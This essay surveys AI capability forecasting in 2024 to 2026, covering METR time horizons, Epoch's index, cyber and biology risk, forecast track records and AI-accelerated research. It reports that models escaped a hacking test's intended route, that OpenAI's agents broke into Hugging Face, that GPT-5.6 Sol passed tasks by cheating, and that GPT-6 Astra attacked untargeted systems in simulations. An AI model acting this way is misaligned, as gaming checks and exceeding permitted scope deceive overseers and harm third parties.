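In March 2024 Ben Nassi and two colleagues demonstrated Morris II, a worm made of instructions that spread between AI email assistants. They meant it as a warning, according to Raconteur, but Nassi said it was too soon to estimate the threat. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* draws on a 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. It suggests that worms could plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers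 to exploit the most serious software flaws. The demonstration and the paper both concern worms built by people, and neither describes what happened in July 2026. *The rise of Moltbook*, a February 2026 article, used the Morris worm to warn about harmful instructions spreading through networks of AI agents, but it doesn't describe the July events either.

Hurst (2025) came closer in *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems*, written in February of that year. He linked the Morris worm to AI systems that get around the limits set for them, but he also included Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, and a software fault that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital. His examples were so varied that the comparison would have looked good after almost any accident involving software.

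After an accident, it is easy to find someone who seems to have predicted it. If twenty writers each compare AI with a different past accident, and each comparison has a 10% chance of resembling the next real accident by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one writer will seem to have foreseen it.

One of Hurst's more recent examples is harder to dismiss as luck. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had been given a broken hacking problem and had got the answer by an unintended route through the test system. The episode harmed no outsiders, and OpenAI published it as a curiosity of testing. Twenty-two months later OpenAI ran the same kind of test on far more capable models, again with some problems that couldn't be solved as intended.

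## The lengthening tasks of AI systems, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's hacking test did far more damage in 2026 than in 2024, partly because its models could by then complete much longer tasks. METR, whose staff helped to investigate the break-in, tracks this growth with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the leading models had risen from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Forecasters now use this trend much as cryptographers used Moore's law.

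### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out one kind of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

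Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β measures how steeply success falls with task length. If a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve gives it a 33% chance on a four-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. The researchers then plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

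A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

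### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again. The first five rows below come from that release.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
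| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' estimates by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

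People quote different doubling times for AI time horizons because they fit the trend line to different periods. We can test these doubling times on the 346 days between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6. For example, a doubling time of 89 days would mean 3.9 doublings over that period, which would multiply the time horizon by about 15, to roughly 15 hours.

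| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 3 hours |
| 143 days | Models from 2024 only, in Kwa and colleagues' paper | 5 hours |
| About 4 months | Several estimates published in 2026 | 7 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, in the January 2026 release | 15 hours |

The 89-day line comes closest to the measured value of about 12 hours, but METR published it in January 2026, using data that already covered most of the period. The seven-month trend was the real forecast, and it was too low by a factor of about four. Even the fast end of its 95% range, a doubling every 166 days, gives 4.2 hours.

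The scale also changed during the test. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which would have fit the 89-day line almost perfectly, but less than two weeks later it corrected the value to 12 hours. If METR had used only its private tasks, the figure would have been 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicts. The difference comes mostly from four public tasks in machine-learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Still, which trend seems to fit can depend on a handful of tasks. All these versions give a doubling time shorter than seven months, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

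The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of the uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the slope. The slope would change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this check couldn't detect that.

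Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time used. Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2028 on the seven-month trend, in May 2027 on the four-month trend, and in January 2027 on the 89-day trend. As with Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, an error in the rate matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

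### Where the measurements run out

METR has few tasks long enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31. By February 2026, METR described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its progress report (2026), meaning the best models could already do most of it. In May, a little over three months after releasing the set, METR warned that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so this one approached saturation unusually fast.

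The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which inflated the predicted success rate on long tasks.

The same shallow curve exaggerates the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it does reliably. METR estimates Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then (1/2)^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is about a third of h. With the easy failures removed,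 Opus 4.6's ratio would be about a quarter, much closer to Ord's third, so the real gap is probably smaller than a factor of ten.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave one of more than 270 hours, nine times the length of METR's longest task. METR did not consider either value robust.

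Horizons are also much shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. Models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate based on METR's scale would be 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

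Some of this gap arises because METR times outsiders who have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Dividing 33 by these figures leaves a gap of two to seven times, which could come from vague instructions and results that no program can check.

Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This claim is more damaging than the 33-fold gap, which would close in under two years if the horizon doubled every four months. But the evidence can't settle the matter, because it covers only five months at one company, and because researchers may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would keep its success rate down even as it improved.

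Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published on 20 November, uses much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a program could check the answer. They did worse on other tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so it makes sense that METR's original tasks overstate the models' abilities.

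### A general index and a sudden jump

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On the index's arbitrary scale, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports 167 for OpenAI's newest flagship model in September 2026.

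Epoch estimates growth since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. These figures imply a doubling about every four months, which agrees with the middle estimate for METR's trend. The agreement suggests that METR's trend is not peculiar to its tasks, though it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from comparing the same models on both scales.

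A smooth index can hide jumps in single benchmarks. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% on 3 September. Astra reached its score only about three months earlier than a line through the first two results would predict, far too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a large discontinuity. But a plan made in April that assumed scores would stay around 0.5% would have been badly wrong by September.

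The score also depended on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the 63% score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score may matter more for judging the risk of misuse, since an attacker would use whatever tools worked best.

### From longer tasks to danger

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) state the usual inference that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". They illustrate it with a rising curve, but say the curve doesn't represent any particular forecast. The inference holds better for some dangers than for others.

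Forecasting risk from task length works best for hacking, because breaking into a computer system is itself a long software task. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was a little under five months. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. A defender who relied on the first estimate would have expected tasks to become about 2.8 times longer in a year, but even the second estimate implied more than a fivefold increase.

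The risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models also rose quickly. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch, and described this as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model, which roughly means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The seven months between these dates are not a measured rate of progress, because both dates reflect the company's judgement and the levels have no fixed distance between them. The Critical label was also a late warning, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

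A model's time horizon doesn't show how the model will use its capabilities. The institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets it had not been asked to touch, by tampering with software they relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Neither figure shows how often this would happen with the safeguards on.

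For biological weapons, test scores are weaker evidence of danger. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

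This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Those with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis suggested a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the sequence that the trial would have missed a true doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. If time horizons have doubled every four months, they have grown about 13-fold since the trial ended in August 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

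### How the forecasts have scored

Few forecasts about advanced AI have reached the date when they can be checked. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust. But there are some early results.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario of fast AI development. Its writers later graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They also judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. They were grading their own work, but the 65% figure suggests they weren't very generous.

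The scenario's later predictions have had mixed reviews. Naam says that it overestimated, by more than a factor of 100, the length of real research tasks that models complete reliably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that AI's contribution to AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because Naam is looking at task length and Mowshowitz at how much faster research goes when people use the models.

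The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has more often found the opposite error. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had reached it. FRI now runs a regular panel and says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

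That should make people cautious about the same panel's long-range answers. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The question required AI to beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than scoring well on a benchmark. A panel that underestimates benchmark scores might still be right that offices will take decades to automate, but its record gives little reason to be confident either way.

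METR's seven-month trend was also too slow. Over the past two years, simple extrapolation and expert opinion have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while one detailed and dramatic scenario overestimated it for the first year it covered.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether these trends continue depends on what drives them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) break the growth of effective computing power into better chips (about 1.5 times a year), more spending on chips (2.5 times) and more efficient methods (3 times), which multiply to roughly 11 times a year. If spending stopped growing, effective computing power would grow 4.5 times a year, and a four-month doubling time that depended on that growth would lengthen to about six and a half months. If AI systems made researchers much more productive, growth could speed up instead.

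METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI doing research work caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

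Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, since it needs the company's permission to investigate.

There are other explanations for the faster growth. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals. The best public score on Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, hardly faster than before. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when three unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't compare those with other companies' unreleased models. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increases in spending and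 other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

Even if METR is right, a twofold speed-up need not lead to a fourfold one. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If AI does a share f of the research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/12) times as fast, which equals 2 when f is about 55%. Even if AI became so fast that this 55% took no time, research would go only 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Further acceleration would have to come from the other 45%, which probably includes waiting for experiments to run and deciding which are worth running. Models were weak at this kind of judgement in METR's November tests. The exact share means little, because it is calculated from the employees'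 own estimate of their productivity.

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the METR report strongly supports the first link. It supports the second only slightly, because a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out an early bottleneck but not a later one. It gives the third some support, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, and is moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

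METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when such bottlenecks will set in, and recommend measuring how far AI has automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any plan that assumes slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Anthropic already has its own threshold, the point at which AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. It has said that by then it will have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached the threshold. After the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that it apparently had.

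The report changed several forecasts within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his expected date back but now thinks that AI progress will accelerate out of control in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. If neither has happened by May 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, because he didn't say how large a chance he meant.
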